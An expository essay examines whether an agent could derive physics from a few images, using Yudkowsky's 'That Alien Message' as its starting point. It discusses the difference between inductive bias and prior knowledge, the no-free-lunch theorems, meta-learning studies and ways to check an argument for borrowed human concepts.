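# Inductive Bias and Prior Knowledge in Claims That an Agent Could Derive Physics from Observation

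## The claim that a few images are enough to find the laws of physics

Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a good enough reasoner could work out the basic structure of the world from very little data. A handful of pictures might be enough to show that space has three dimensions, or even how gravity works. Much of the argument goes back to one passage in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with commentary by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of AI. Yudkowsky imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", a machine that reasons by probability far better than any person, using a webcam to watch an apple fall. By the third frame, he writes, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the bending of space and time by matter. Newtonian mechanics might rank higher, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under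 direct consideration". A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass, whose shape depends on the balance of forces along it.

Critics reply that such arguments rely on concepts that people learned by living in the world and that the imagined machine would lack. Both sides tend to blur the distinction between inductive bias, the preferences any learner needs in order to learn at all, and prior knowledge, the information a learner has about this particular world before observing it.

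### The story and the view it opposes

The webcam passage is the moral of a story set on an alternative Earth, where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the sky begin to change brightness by a factor of exactly 256, up or down, one star every 1.005 seconds. The changes arrive in perfect sequence at Earth but look less orderly from elsewhere. People treat brightening and dimming as the two digits of a binary code and start looking for patterns.

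They find some within hours. The digits fall into groups of 32, each with four subgroups of eight, and neighbouring groups resemble one another. After 16,384 digits the sequence almost begins to repeat, with group 513 differing from group 1 in only six of its 32 digits. This suggests a grid 512 groups wide, perhaps a picture in four colours, although the digits change less from side to side than from top to bottom, which would be unexpected in an ordinary picture. The stars stop after 256 rows, about four million digits sent over a month and a half. After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a flat view of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change step by step under fixed rules.

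Ten years later a second grid starts to arrive. Within 128 digits it fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. The third grid, after another decade, gives information about acceleration, and the physicists have to make a major repair to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. As a sensible safeguard, Yudkowsky has a group of bright students occasionally see only the first 32 rows of the grid, form a theory and predict the other 224, so that nobody can win by tailoring a complicated theory to the whole grid afterwards. The humans eventually get out, and Yudkowsky reveals that they stand for an AI in a box and the rather dim senders stand for its makers.

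The story provides no evidence, because its author decided that the grid was a view of solid objects under tidy laws, which guaranteed that the physicists would succeed. It does vividly illustrate how much work a fast and patient mind could do on a small amount of data.

Yudkowsky aims the claim at people who say that finite sensory data limits what anyone can deduce about the outside world. He agrees that there is a limit. One more binary digit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a digit carries none about a quantity that is uncorrelated with it across the worlds the reasoner thinks probable. But he argues that the limit is far higher than people suppose, and compares it to the power output of a supernova, which is also bounded but enormous.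 Twenty digits that each halve the remaining possibilities are enough to pick one out of about a million, and the first grid has four million digits, though many of them may be redundant.

Yudkowsky gave a stronger version of the opposing view than the one he quotes in his preceding post, *Einstein's Speed* (2008). He imagines another Earth whose physicists reached relativity by patching older theory with one measured correction after another. They would insist that nobody, not even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence, could have derived relativity from the slow drift of Mercury's orbit alone, because many ad hoc theories fit that drift. Yudkowsky answers that Einstein worked the theory out in an armchair and used Mercury only to check it. That is a fair point about how few new measurements a good physicist needs, but it is less relevant to a mind starting from nothing, since Einstein started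 with Newton's mechanics, the known behaviour of light and the fact that all bodies fall alike.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) illustrates the limit with an everyday example. Someone says that they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence, however great, can tell from that statement whether the third is male or female, because the statement doesn't contain that information. More context, such as a page of family photographs, might settle it, and the post argues that learning gravity from a falling apple likewise takes further evidence or context.

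### Updating, simplicity and pictures

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising probabilities as data arrive. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior. One multiplies each prior by the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a drawer holds 999 fair coins and one with two heads. Someone takes a coin at random and throws ten heads in a row. A fair coin does that once in 1,024 tries on average and the two-headed coin does it every time, so the odds go from 999 to 1 against the two-headed coin to slightly better than even in its favour. If its prior had been zero, no number of heads would have raised its probability.

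Updating does not change the relative probabilities of hypotheses that predict exactly the same data. To choose between them, people use Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis. Most people who see 1, 2, 4 expect the next number to be 8, because they assume the numbers keep doubling. The rule "1, 2, 4, then 1,000 for ever" fits the three numbers just as well, but it is little more than a list with an arbitrary ending. A Bayesian applies the razor by giving simpler hypotheses larger priors. Solomonoff induction, the ideal Yudkowsky appeals to, does this for every hypothesis a computer program can express, which would require infinite computing power.

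In the webcam case, the data are digital images, which a machine receives as lists of numbers. In a small grey image, 0 might stand for black and 255 for white. The list 0, 0, 255, 255 then represents a black row above a white row if the image is two pixels wide, or a single row that is half black and half white if it is four pixels wide. The four numbers alone don't specify the width. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, contains 921,600 numbers.

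A camera produces such a list by projection, a mapping from a space to one with fewer dimensions. In the simplest model of a camera, a point that lies X to the side, Y up and Z away from the lens appears in the image at X/Z and Y/Z, multiplied by a fixed scale factor. So an apple 8 centimetres wide at one metre and a 16-centimetre ball at two metres have the same width in the image. Recovering the scene from the image means choosing among all the scenes that would have produced the same image.

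Computer graphics routinely goes in the forward direction, from a scene to an image. Scratchapixel, a website that teaches the subject, introduces it through ray tracing. For each pixel, a ray tracer extends a line from the viewpoint through that pixel, finds the first shape on the line and colours the pixel to match. If a red ball of radius 1 has its centre five units straight ahead, the middle line meets the ball after four units. Lines within about 11.5 degrees of the middle one also meet it and the rest miss, so the image is a red disc on an empty background. A basic ray tracer needs geometry but no laws of motion. In a 2022 forum argument, it was the step from raw pixels to a three-dimensional world.

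### What "under direct consideration" could mean

People who argue about the webcam passage often defend one claim and attack another. The sequence 1, 2, 4 helps to distinguish the claims, because it has a less obvious continuation than doubling. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest number of regions the lines can make inside is 1 for one point, 2 for two and 4 for three, followed by 8, 16 and, at six points, 31. The first three terms fit the circle rule and the doubling rule equally well. Similarly, a webcam video of an apple falling across a room would fit both Einstein's and Newton's theories, because their predictions differ by far less than the webcam could register.

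On the weakest reading, Yudkowsky's claim is that the machine can represent relativity as a hypothesis. A learner able to represent every computer program can represent the circle rule before it sees any numbers, and some program for relativity before it sees any webcam frames, so the frames contribute nothing. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, makes the same point with a monkey at a typewriter, which could produce Newton's equations though nobody would say it had deduced them. One commenter under Yudkowsky's story objected that even this weak claim assumes a computer could calculate the universe's behaviour, and saw no good reason to believe that.

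Yudkowsky more likely means that relativity would have noticeable probability, enough for the machine to spend effort on it. After seeing 1, 2, 4, someone who has met the circle puzzle might give the circle rule one chance in fifty, while someone who has not will give it almost none. Both have seen the same three numbers, so the difference comes entirely from what they already knew. Likewise, relativity and Newton's theory predict the same thing for the three frames. If relativity still gets noticeable probability, its standing against Newton's theory comes from the prior, and one has to ask what went into that prior.

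The claim that a theory would be the best supported of all is much stronger. Yudkowsky does not make it for relativity, since he allows that Newton's mechanics may rank above it. titotal reads him as saying that Newton's law of gravity would be near the top of the machine's list after three frames, and that relativity would have a decently high likelihood after one picture of an apple and one of grass. The words "dominant hypothesis" lend themselves to that reading. titotal objects to the claim on physical grounds, including that the gravitational pull between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect.

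None of this settles whether a machine that could exist would have enough computation to find the theory. Yudkowsky's theoretical limit assumes infinite computing power and a simulation of every universe with simple physics. The webcam sentence is about something more like a device, and in the story a planet of geniuses gets ten years for each frame. Under *That Alien Message*, a commenter named Pearson asked for a trial in which someone would build a limited version of the ideal learner, show it a picture of bent grass or three frames of a ball, and see what it produced. Pearson would have been surprised to get anything like modern physics. Yudkowsky replied that if anyone has an AI capable of this game, either they have already made it safe or humanity is finished. That may be true of a machine that passes the trial, but it is a poor reason not to test the weak machines Pearson had in mind.

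### The person imagining the deduction already knows the answer

The simplest objection is that whoever imagines the deduction already knows about space, cameras and gravity. For example, in an early comment on the story, Marcello listed what an AI could learn from a video of a falling rock: the strength of the planet's gravity, the density of the air from small deviations from free fall, the planet's composition from the look of the rock, the camera's construction from its lens flares, and even that the camera's makers use sight instead of sonar. Another commenter, Caledonian, replied that Marcello was assuming the AI knew that it was dealing with a planet, that gravitational fields exist, what minerals look like, and how optics and human eyes work.

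Marcello conceded that a few of the items assumed which universe the AI was in, but argued that with a long enough film, the AI would not need the background knowledge in principle. It could try every possible body of background knowledge and keep the one that best explained the film. Marcello added that nobody has that much computing power in practice, though intelligent minds do find shortcuts through searches that look impossible. With this argument, the claim is defensible, but it is now about an ideal machine rather than one that someone might build.

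Other commenters applied the objection to the story itself. One wrote that its physicists can decode the grid because "they already have an internal world to compare it to", while an AI with a couple of frames and no prior experience has none. Another conceded that even a single bit permits endless hypotheses about its cause, but added that the resulting search space is infinite and "very flat", with hardly anything to favour one hypothesis over another.

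Yudkowsky anticipated the first of these. He writes that minds from a universe with different physics, who had never encountered a three-dimensional space projected onto a flat grid, would still think of the idea, because their mathematicians would have invented vector spaces and projections anyway. They would also have calculus without ever seeing a billiard ball accelerate, because they would have needed it for other problems. Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century, before Einstein had a use for it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a concept can only come from encountering an instance of it, but it only explains how projection becomes one of the candidate hypotheses. Mathematicians also invent 57-dimensional spaces, and the machine still needs some basis for favoring three dimensions and a lens over those.

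The strongest case for Yudkowsky's side is that the laws of physics are short and a frame holds close to a million numbers. A reasoner that tests every short rule against all those numbers does not need to be told about space, because a three-dimensional scene viewed from one point will account for the outlines, shading and movement more briefly than any rule about flat patches of colour. On this view, people who find the claim absurd are judging it by the speed of their own thinking.

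The case against the claim is that many different worlds are consistent with three frames of an apple. If two worlds would produce the same pixels, even a very intelligent agent needs a prior to choose between them. When the argument is told, that prior usually comes from a narrator who grew up in this world and already knows the right answer. Yudkowsky's side has to show that a general preference for short rules would favor solid objects and a camera over rival explanations, without help from anyone who has seen either.

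## What inductive bias is and how it differs from prior knowledge

A general preference for short rules is an inductive bias, while familiarity with cameras is prior knowledge. Much of what a learner would need to infer physics from pixels is harder to classify, and the same assumption can look like either one depending on how people describe it.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Prior knowledge always works as a bias, because a learner that knows something about a world will prefer hypotheses that agree with what it knows. People call prior knowledge built-in when a designer or evolution supplied it. The dispute is over whether a given bias also contains information about our world.

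### Why a learner without bias cannot generalise

In machine learning, a learner is a function that takes in data and returns a hypothesis, which is a rule that covers both the data and new cases. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all the rules it can represent. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the data. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and then broaden it. Mitchell argued that a learner with no bias cannot generalise.

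Suppose three switches, A, B and C, control a lamp in some unknown way. The switches have eight settings and the lamp can be on or off in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Someone tries five settings. The lamp is off when all three switches are down, when only B is up and when only C is up. It is on when only A is up and when only A and C are up. Eight of the 256 rules fit all five observations, and they differ only on the three untried settings.

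| Rule for when the lamp is on | Only A down | Only C down | All up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is up | off | on | on |
| A is up and B is down | off | off | off |
| A is up, or B and C are both up | on | on | on |
| If B is up, C is up; if B is down, A is up | on | off | on |
| A is up, unless B and C are both up | off | on | off |
| Either A is up or B and C are both up, but not all three | on | on | off |
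| A is up, unless B is up and C is down | off | off | on |
| A is up and B is down, or only A is down | on | off | off |

In each column, four rules predict "on" and four predict "off". Any other set of five observations would leave the same even split, because the surviving rules fill in the untried settings in every possible way. A learner that represents all 256 rules and prefers none of them can reproduce the five results but has to guess the rest at random. Most people would bet on the first rule because it mentions only one switch. That preference is a bias that the observations don't support, since they fit the last rule in the table just as well. With three switches, one can try the remaining settings, but almost all possible webcam frames will never be seen.

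### No free lunch

A learner that predicts by the first rule gets all three untried settings right under one of the eight rules, two right under three rules, one right under three rules and none right under one. A learner that always makes the opposite prediction has the same record. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this in the 1990s, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. For yes-or-no questions, every learning algorithm gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average if every possible way of answering them has equal weight.

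Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On Wolpert's reading, even cross-validation, the common practice of keeping whichever method best predicts data held back from training, has no more formal justification than keeping the method that predicts those data worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) uses the example of two scientists, and holds that there is no a priori basis for preferring one's hypothesis to the other's. The paper also expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Each list has an entry for every possible target function. Roughly, one list records how probable each function is in the world and the other records how strongly the learner favours it, so a learner does well when it favours the functions that are probable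 in its world.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept the mathematics but reject Wolpert's conclusion. They object mainly to the equal weights. If all 256 rules for the lamp are equally probable, the chance that it comes on in an untried setting is one half after five observations, and still one half after seven. Equal weights therefore amount to certainty that the lamp's behaviour in one setting has no bearing on its behaviour in any other, even though they look like an absence of assumptions. All learners do equally badly in such a world because nobody can learn there. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needed to justify this assumption and never did.

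They keep the weaker claim that any algorithm whose only input is data will do badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This claim doesn't need equal weights. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines the ideal method that Yudkowsky appeals to, likewise holds that every learning method has restrictive assumptions. It adds that any predictor has a simplicity bias under some suitable measure of length. Calling a learner's bias "simplicity" therefore tells us little unless we know the language in which it measures a rule's length.

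Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms take a second input besides the data, which they call a model. Bayes's rule, for example, gives no answer until someone supplies a prior. Whether an algorithm makes good use of its assumptions, which mathematicians can often prove, is a separate question from whether those assumptions are true of the case at hand. They borrow the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that every inference from experience needs some assumption, but that it does not follow that all inferences need the same one. They concede that this leaves a regress, because each local assumption needs its own justification, perhaps from earlier experience that relied on further assumptions.

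The second input to the webcam argument, the prior, therefore needs close examination, because a prior can hold mere bias, knowledge or both. In the example of the drawer with 999 fair coins and one two-headed coin, the one-in-a-thousand prior for picking the two-headed coin came from someone who knew what was in the drawer. A rule that halves a program's prior probability for each extra binary digit of length requires no such knowledge. Bayes's rule works the same way with both priors.

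### What a Bayesian model has built in

Bayesian models can seem not to learn anything, because the modeller has to write down the hypothesis space in advance and so the right answer is on the list from the start. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about people. He argued that testing whether something is a carburettor requires already having the concept of a carburettor, so people cannot acquire that concept by testing hypotheses. He concluded that most everyday concepts must be innate.

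Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, replies by separating the hypotheses a learner can represent, its latent hypothesis space, from those it is actively considering, its explicit one. Perfors compares the learner to an English typewriter with endless paper, which could produce *The Tempest* but not a Vermeer painting or a poem in Russian. The latent space is all the documents the typewriter could produce, and the explicit space is the pages typed so far. Learning consists of moving hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one and then evaluating them.

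Nothing enters the latent space from outside. If something did, some process would have to produce it, and everything that process could produce would form a larger latent space that had existed all along. The only alternative is that new hypotheses appear at random, with no explanation. In this sense every concept a brain can represent is innate, a point of Fodor's that Perfors calls "true but trivial".

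The argument works, and it rules out any demand that an agent start with no hypothesis space. It also fits the weakest reading of the webcam passage, which is that the machine can represent general relativity. But arriving at general relativity within three frames is much harder than being able to represent it. A typist who has read Shakespeare will produce *The Tempest* long before one who hits keys at random, even if they use identical typewriters. Perfors treats efficient search, including where it begins and how long it takes, as a separate question. Prior knowledge can affect that search by changing the order in which a learner tries its hypotheses, even when the hypothesis space is completely general.

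Learners can also acquire some of their assumptions. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, a learner weighs hypotheses at two or more levels, and the higher levels govern what it expects at the lower ones. For example, a learner drawing marbles from several bags might start by giving equal probability to two higher-level hypotheses. One is that each bag has a single colour, equally likely to be black or white, and the other is that every bag is an even mixture of both. The learner draws four marbles from each of three bags, replacing each marble before the next draw, and the four from each bag match. The chance of drawing four blacks from a bag is one in two under the single-colour hypothesis and one in 16 under the mixed one, and the same is true of four whites. Each bag therefore favours the single-colour hypothesis by a factor of eight, so after three bags the learner considers it 512 times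 as probable as the other.

Now the learner draws one black marble from a fourth bag. It will expect the next one to be black with a probability of about 99.9%, compared with 75% if it had not seen the first three bags. The assumption that each bag has a single colour makes the learner generalise strongly from one marble, as a strong bias would, but the learner acquired that assumption from these particular bags. Perfors notes that a modeller still has to build in the higher-level space, but that the constraints are weaker, and that learning in such large spaces does not always take more data.

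### Five ways to draw the line

People have tried to distinguish inductive bias from prior knowledge by asking whether an assumption is general or specific to one domain, whether data can override it, whether it is a procedure or a stated fact, whether the learner got it from earlier data, and whether it would be useful in many possible worlds or only in ours.

The first system favors short programs. The second is a convolutional neural network. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of connection strengths, called weights. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over the whole image, so it treats a patch of pixels the same way wherever the patch lies. The third system stores each object's position as three coordinates. The fourth has the inverse-square law built in, so gravity between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

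| Assumption | Domain | Can data override it? | Form | Origin | Worlds where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | any | yes | procedure | debatable | any with short regularities |
| Convolution | grids, such as images | not within a layer | procedure | designers who knew about images | those where nearby points belong together and patterns recur |
| Three coordinates | objects in space | no | data structure | designers' experience of space | those with three dimensions of space |
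| Inverse-square law | certain forces | only if the exponent can vary | fact | centuries of astronomy | those with that law |

The rows at either end of the table are roughly as expected, except in the column on overriding. The middle rows are harder, and each criterion has its own problem.

The domain criterion has a long history in the debate between nativists and empiricists about the human mind. Robert Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, applies it to machines. A nativist system starts with some domain-specific features, while an empiricist system starts with only general ones. Long distinguishes whether nativism is the only possible route to human-level AI from whether it is the most practical one, two questions that people often conflate. Long's answer to the first is clearly no. Arguments that people must have innate knowledge rest on how little data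 children get, and AI systems often get far more. Long also considers evolution a compelling argument against nativism. The practical question involves a trade-off, since designers can either build useful machinery in directly or let a system evolve or learn it. Long judges the empiricist route much more viable because, over the past decade, methods that use more data and computation have kept outperforming methods that encode what people think is the right knowledge.

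That gives good reason to think that a machine could learn physics from a great deal of data. It is a weaker reason in the webcam case, where the claim is that three frames are enough and the machine has as little data as any child. The criterion also misclassifies some cases. Conservation of energy applies to apples, engines and stars, so within our universe it is about as general as an assumption can be. But it is still information about our universe, because someone could simulate a universe where energy is not conserved.

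Whether data can override an assumption does not depend on what the assumption is about. A soft bias makes some hypotheses less probable, and a hard one leaves them out of the hypothesis space. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a learner with a fixed language for its concepts may be unable to describe the right concept, and so can never learn it. They suggested a way for the learner to extend its language. Convolution is a very hard bias. Connecting every pixel of a 640 by 480 grey image freely to every pixel of an equally large output would take about 94 billion adjustable weights, while a three-by-three convolution has nine. Yet few people would call convolution knowledge of physics. The inverse-square law, by contrast, can be quite a soft bias. A programmer might give 99% of the prior to an exponent of two and spread the rest over other values, and a few decent measurements in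 a world of inverse-cube gravity would override that preference.

Form cannot distinguish inductive bias from prior knowledge, because anyone can restate a procedure as a fact. In lecture notes on machine learning, Riddle (1998) defines a learner's inductive bias as a minimal set of assertions that, together with the training data, would account for every classification the learner makes. A learner that considers only one-switch rules for the lamp behaves just like one that assumes that a single switch controls the lamp. Conversely, the inverse-square law becomes a procedure when a programmer writes it into a simulator.

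An assumption's origin matters, but it does not sort assumptions into two kinds either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* reports that philosophers still dispute whether there is any satisfactory general account of innateness. Origin is also complicated for machines, because a program may never have learned its three coordinates from data although its designer did. If one program worked out the inverse-square law from planetary positions and another got it from a programmer, they would make the same predictions from then on. The law's origin determines who deserves credit for it, which is important when someone claims that an agent derived it from observation, but does not determine whether the law is knowledge.

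How widely an assumption is useful across possible worlds comes closest to the distinction people have in mind. A preference for short programs helps in any world with regularities that short programs can describe. Convolution helps in any world whose images have local structure, whatever its gravity, and loses its advantage if someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way. The last two assumptions are useful only in a world much like ours. They are also less independent of each other than they look. The surface of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so an influence that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space weakens with the square of the distance. In the five-dimensional space of Yudkowsky's story, it would weaken with the fourth power. A programmer who builds in three coordinates and even spreading has implicitly built in the inverse-square law.

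The word "many" is a problem for this criterion. Counting worlds, or saying what share of them an assumption suits, requires a way of weighting them, which brings back the problem with the equal weights in the no-free-lunch theorems. Specifying how a world differs from ours avoids this. For example, there is a definite answer to whether an assumption would still help if gravity followed an inverse-cube law, or if space had four dimensions.

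### A prior put in by training

An instructive hard case is an attempt to give a neural network a prior by training it. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) starts from a Bayesian model of formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model builds these rules from a small set of components and assigns higher probability to simpler rules, meaning those that use fewer components.

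McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages from this model. For each one, they copied the network, trained the copy on some strings from the language and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. This is a form of meta-learning, which *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes as a kind of hierarchical Bayesian inference in which the starting weights are the learned prior.

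They tested the result on 56 languages that they had kept out of the training. The network learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian learner. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. On 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, the training made little difference. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell only from 19.75 to 19.67. For a small network given 1/32 of the text, it fell from 57.4 to 51.2. This is what we would expect of a bias, which has the most influence when data are scarce.

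McCoy and Griffiths distinguish their method from pre-training, which means training a network on a large body of general data before teaching it a particular task. They say that pre-training gives a network information, and so a head start on the task, while their method gives it a prior with which to learn new tasks. This is close to the distinction between knowledge and bias, but both methods leave their results in the network's weights, so the results cannot be told apart by where they are stored.

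Later experiments in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) cast doubt on whether meta-training gives a network a preference for simplicity. Goodale and colleagues meta-trained networks on 5,000 languages, favouring simple languages in some runs and complex ones in others. Favouring simple languages did not lead to better results afterwards, as it should have if the training transferred a preference for simplicity. A single well-chosen language could help as much as all 5,000. One such language consists of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, which a learner can master by counting. A type of network that cannot count gained nothing from the same training. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the training gives the network useful parts, such as a counter, although they inferred the counter from behaviour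 and did not look for it inside the network.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method gives the network a favourable starting point but not a prior, because nothing in the later training weighs simplicity against fit. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped that training after six to 15 passes through the data when they had ten or a hundred strings. When Well and colleagues let it run longer, the network fitted its examples more closely but did worse on new strings. They also trained it on 1,000 strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, with at most 16 of each. The network predicted the end of a string correctly up to 38 of each and failed at every greater length, whereas the Bayesian learner had found the rule and would succeed at any length.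 The original score did not reveal this failure because it covered only the 25 most frequent strings. A second comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, disputes that the simulations support any conclusion about learning English quickly.

The network did learn faster, and its score on short strings is undisputed. But a counter seems to account for much of its success, so it would probably be wrong to attribute that success to a preference for simplicity. A counter is useful in many possible worlds, so it hardly counts as knowledge of ours. It is still far more specific than a preference for simplicity, and it happened to suit the test. It is easy to make the same mistake about an imagined superintelligence, which nobody can inspect or run for longer.

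### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Perfors holds that since every learner has a built-in hypothesis space, the interesting questions are how large the space is and how strong or inflexible the prior is. Both are matters of degree. For example, five systems that learn about gravity could differ in how they treat the exponent in the force law. The first allows any value, the second favours whole numbers, the third favours whole numbers up to three, the fourth gives 99% of its prior to two, and the fifth allows only two. No single step in this series turns bias into knowledge. On this view, a preference for short programs and a built-in law of gravity differ only in how much they narrow the hypotheses, and "prior knowledge" is a name for the biases that narrow them most.

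However, two assumptions can exclude equally many possibilities and still differ in kind. In the lamp example, suppose one learner considers only rules in which a single switch decides whether the lamp is on. There are six of these, because any of the three switches could turn the lamp on when up or when down. A second learner has seen part of the wiring diagram, which also leaves six possible rules. Both have excluded 250 of the 256 rules, so their assumptions are equally strong by the measure of size. In a house with different wiring, the first learner's restriction would be as reasonable as before, but the second learner's list would no longer apply.

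Only the second list depended on the wiring. We can test any assumption the same way, by asking whether its source would have supplied a different one if the facts had been different. If gravity had followed an inverse-cube law, a programmer who built in the law of gravity would have written an exponent of three, but one who built in a preference for short programs would have written the same preference. Yudkowsky uses "information" in the same sense, to mean correlation across possible worlds.

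The test does not restore a sharp line, because its results are also matters of degree. Even a preference for short programs depends on one very general fact, that the world has regularities a short program can capture, and one could argue that people trust the preference only because it has worked well in this world. But the test measures how much an assumption depends on the particular facts of our world, which the assumption's strength alone does not show. The objection is right that the border between inductive bias and prior knowledge is blurred, but the distinction is still real.

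### A working classification

Assumptions fall into three groups according to the facts they depend on. Mere bias would be the same in almost any world with regularities. The preference for short programs is an example, as long as nobody has chosen the programming language to suit our physics. Structural assumptions, such as convolution or a counter, depend on a few general features shared by a broad family of worlds. Prior knowledge, such as the inverse-square law, depends on particular facts about our world. It may be built in or learned from earlier data, and some psychologists think infants are born with a little of it.

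An assumption in any of the three groups can be soft or hard, and it can come from different sources, including the person who describes the problem. Concepts such as object, depth, projection and light are categories that people learn from experience and bring to the data. They can enter an argument through its wording, without anyone programming them into a machine.

An assumption also matters more to some claims than to others. A system that stores three coordinates for every object cannot discover that space has three dimensions, because its designer built that in. It might still discover how those objects attract one another, if the designer left the force law open.

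## Checking a written argument for borrowed human concepts

The sentence "the machine notices that the object casts a shadow" gives the machine three human-learned categories (objects, light and the blocking of light) before it has noticed anything. Readers rarely catch this, because they have the same concepts themselves. It helps to take an argument one step at a time and put each step through five checks:

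1. Replace every meaningful word with an arbitrary symbol and see whether the step still follows.
2. Ask what in the data singled out this hypothesis.
3. List rival hypotheses that fit the data equally well.
4. Run the same argument for a reasoner in a world with two or four dimensions of space and see whether it still concludes "three".
5. Ask whose judgment decides that a result looks right.

### Replacing words with symbols

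The AI researcher Drew McDermott proposed the renaming check in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his complaint that programmers who name a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" mislead a lot of people, most of all themselves. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and said that programmers should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it does some part of understanding.

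Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* uses another example from McDermott's paper. A program that stores IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) seems to know something about happiness. If the same entry is written as G1071(G1072, G1073), nobody can tell whether it concerns happiness or hamburgers. Yudkowsky points out that the program can't regenerate the suggestive English names once they are deleted.

One can check a written argument by replacing its terms with meaningless labels and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. For example, "This is an apple, so it is roughly round" becomes "This is a G1, so it is roughly G2", which doesn't follow without the premise that G1s are roughly G2. The writer supplied that premise from prior knowledge. Writing it down is the most useful result of the check, because people can then argue about where the reasoner would have got it.

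Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the same test on language models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They gave the models 360 planning problems, such as delivering packages by truck, and then replaced the name of every action, relation and object with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly relied on the ordinary names, solving 245 problems with them and 231 without. Some models relied on them heavily. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and the older GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to none.

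Renaming does not remove everything a reasoner knows, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure. It identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, even with every familiar word removed. Recognition probably doesn't explain its score, since it lost as many problems (seven) across the four kinds it recognised as across the other four. But a reader may also recognise a camera in a sentence full of G-numbers and fill in the rest without noticing.

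Random strings are a safer choice than dictionary words for renaming the terms of an argument. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a test in which models had to work out the state of a game several steps ahead from rules with renamed terms. Across 35 games, random strings reduced performance least and ordinary dictionary words reduced it most, apparently because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules.

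### Asking what singled the hypothesis out

Yudkowsky illustrates the second check in *Privileging the Hypothesis* with a murder in Largeville, a town of a million people, where the killer leaves no clues. A detective suggests considering the hypothesis that Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Lane did it. Snodgrass could be the murderer, but the detective has skipped most of the work of narrowing down the suspects. Getting from a million people to ten takes about 17 clues that each halve the field, and picking one of the ten takes only three or four more.

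Weak evidence looks strong once someone has named a suspect. Three detectives in Largeville each name a personal enemy, and of these suspects only Mortimer has brown hair. When a witness reports that the killer had brown hair, the police conclude that Mortimer did it, although Largeville must have many other brown-haired residents.

"Perhaps the pixels are a projection of a three-dimensional scene" can be a hypothesis singled out without evidence. Someone who proposes it should be able to point to something in the numbers that suggests projections, or give an order for trying hypotheses, settled before anyone looked at the answer, in which projections come up early. The second defence is legitimate, though the search may take a long time. A detective who questions everyone in town in alphabetical order isn't singling anyone out.

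### Rivals, other worlds and the human eye

Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, illustrate the problem of rivals with a theatre workshop. A customer brings in a picture made of nine grey parallelograms and asks for a physical scene that looks the same. The painter offers to paint all nine shapes on a flat sheet for $193. The lighting designer would aim nine specially shaped spotlights at a white sheet for $278. The metalworker would cut and bend a very odd object that looks right from exactly one position, for $155. The supervisor suggests painting stripes on a square sheet and folding it into a zigzag, which costs $47. (At the workshop's listed prices it should be $57, but it is still the cheapest.)

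All four scenes produce the same picture, and people see the cheapest one. But Adelson and Pentland admit that the prices were "simply chosen to make the story come out right". If the painter charged 50 cents for each side of a shape instead of five dollars, the flat painting would cost $31 and be the cheapest. They also concede that the supervisor announced the solution without explaining how to find it.

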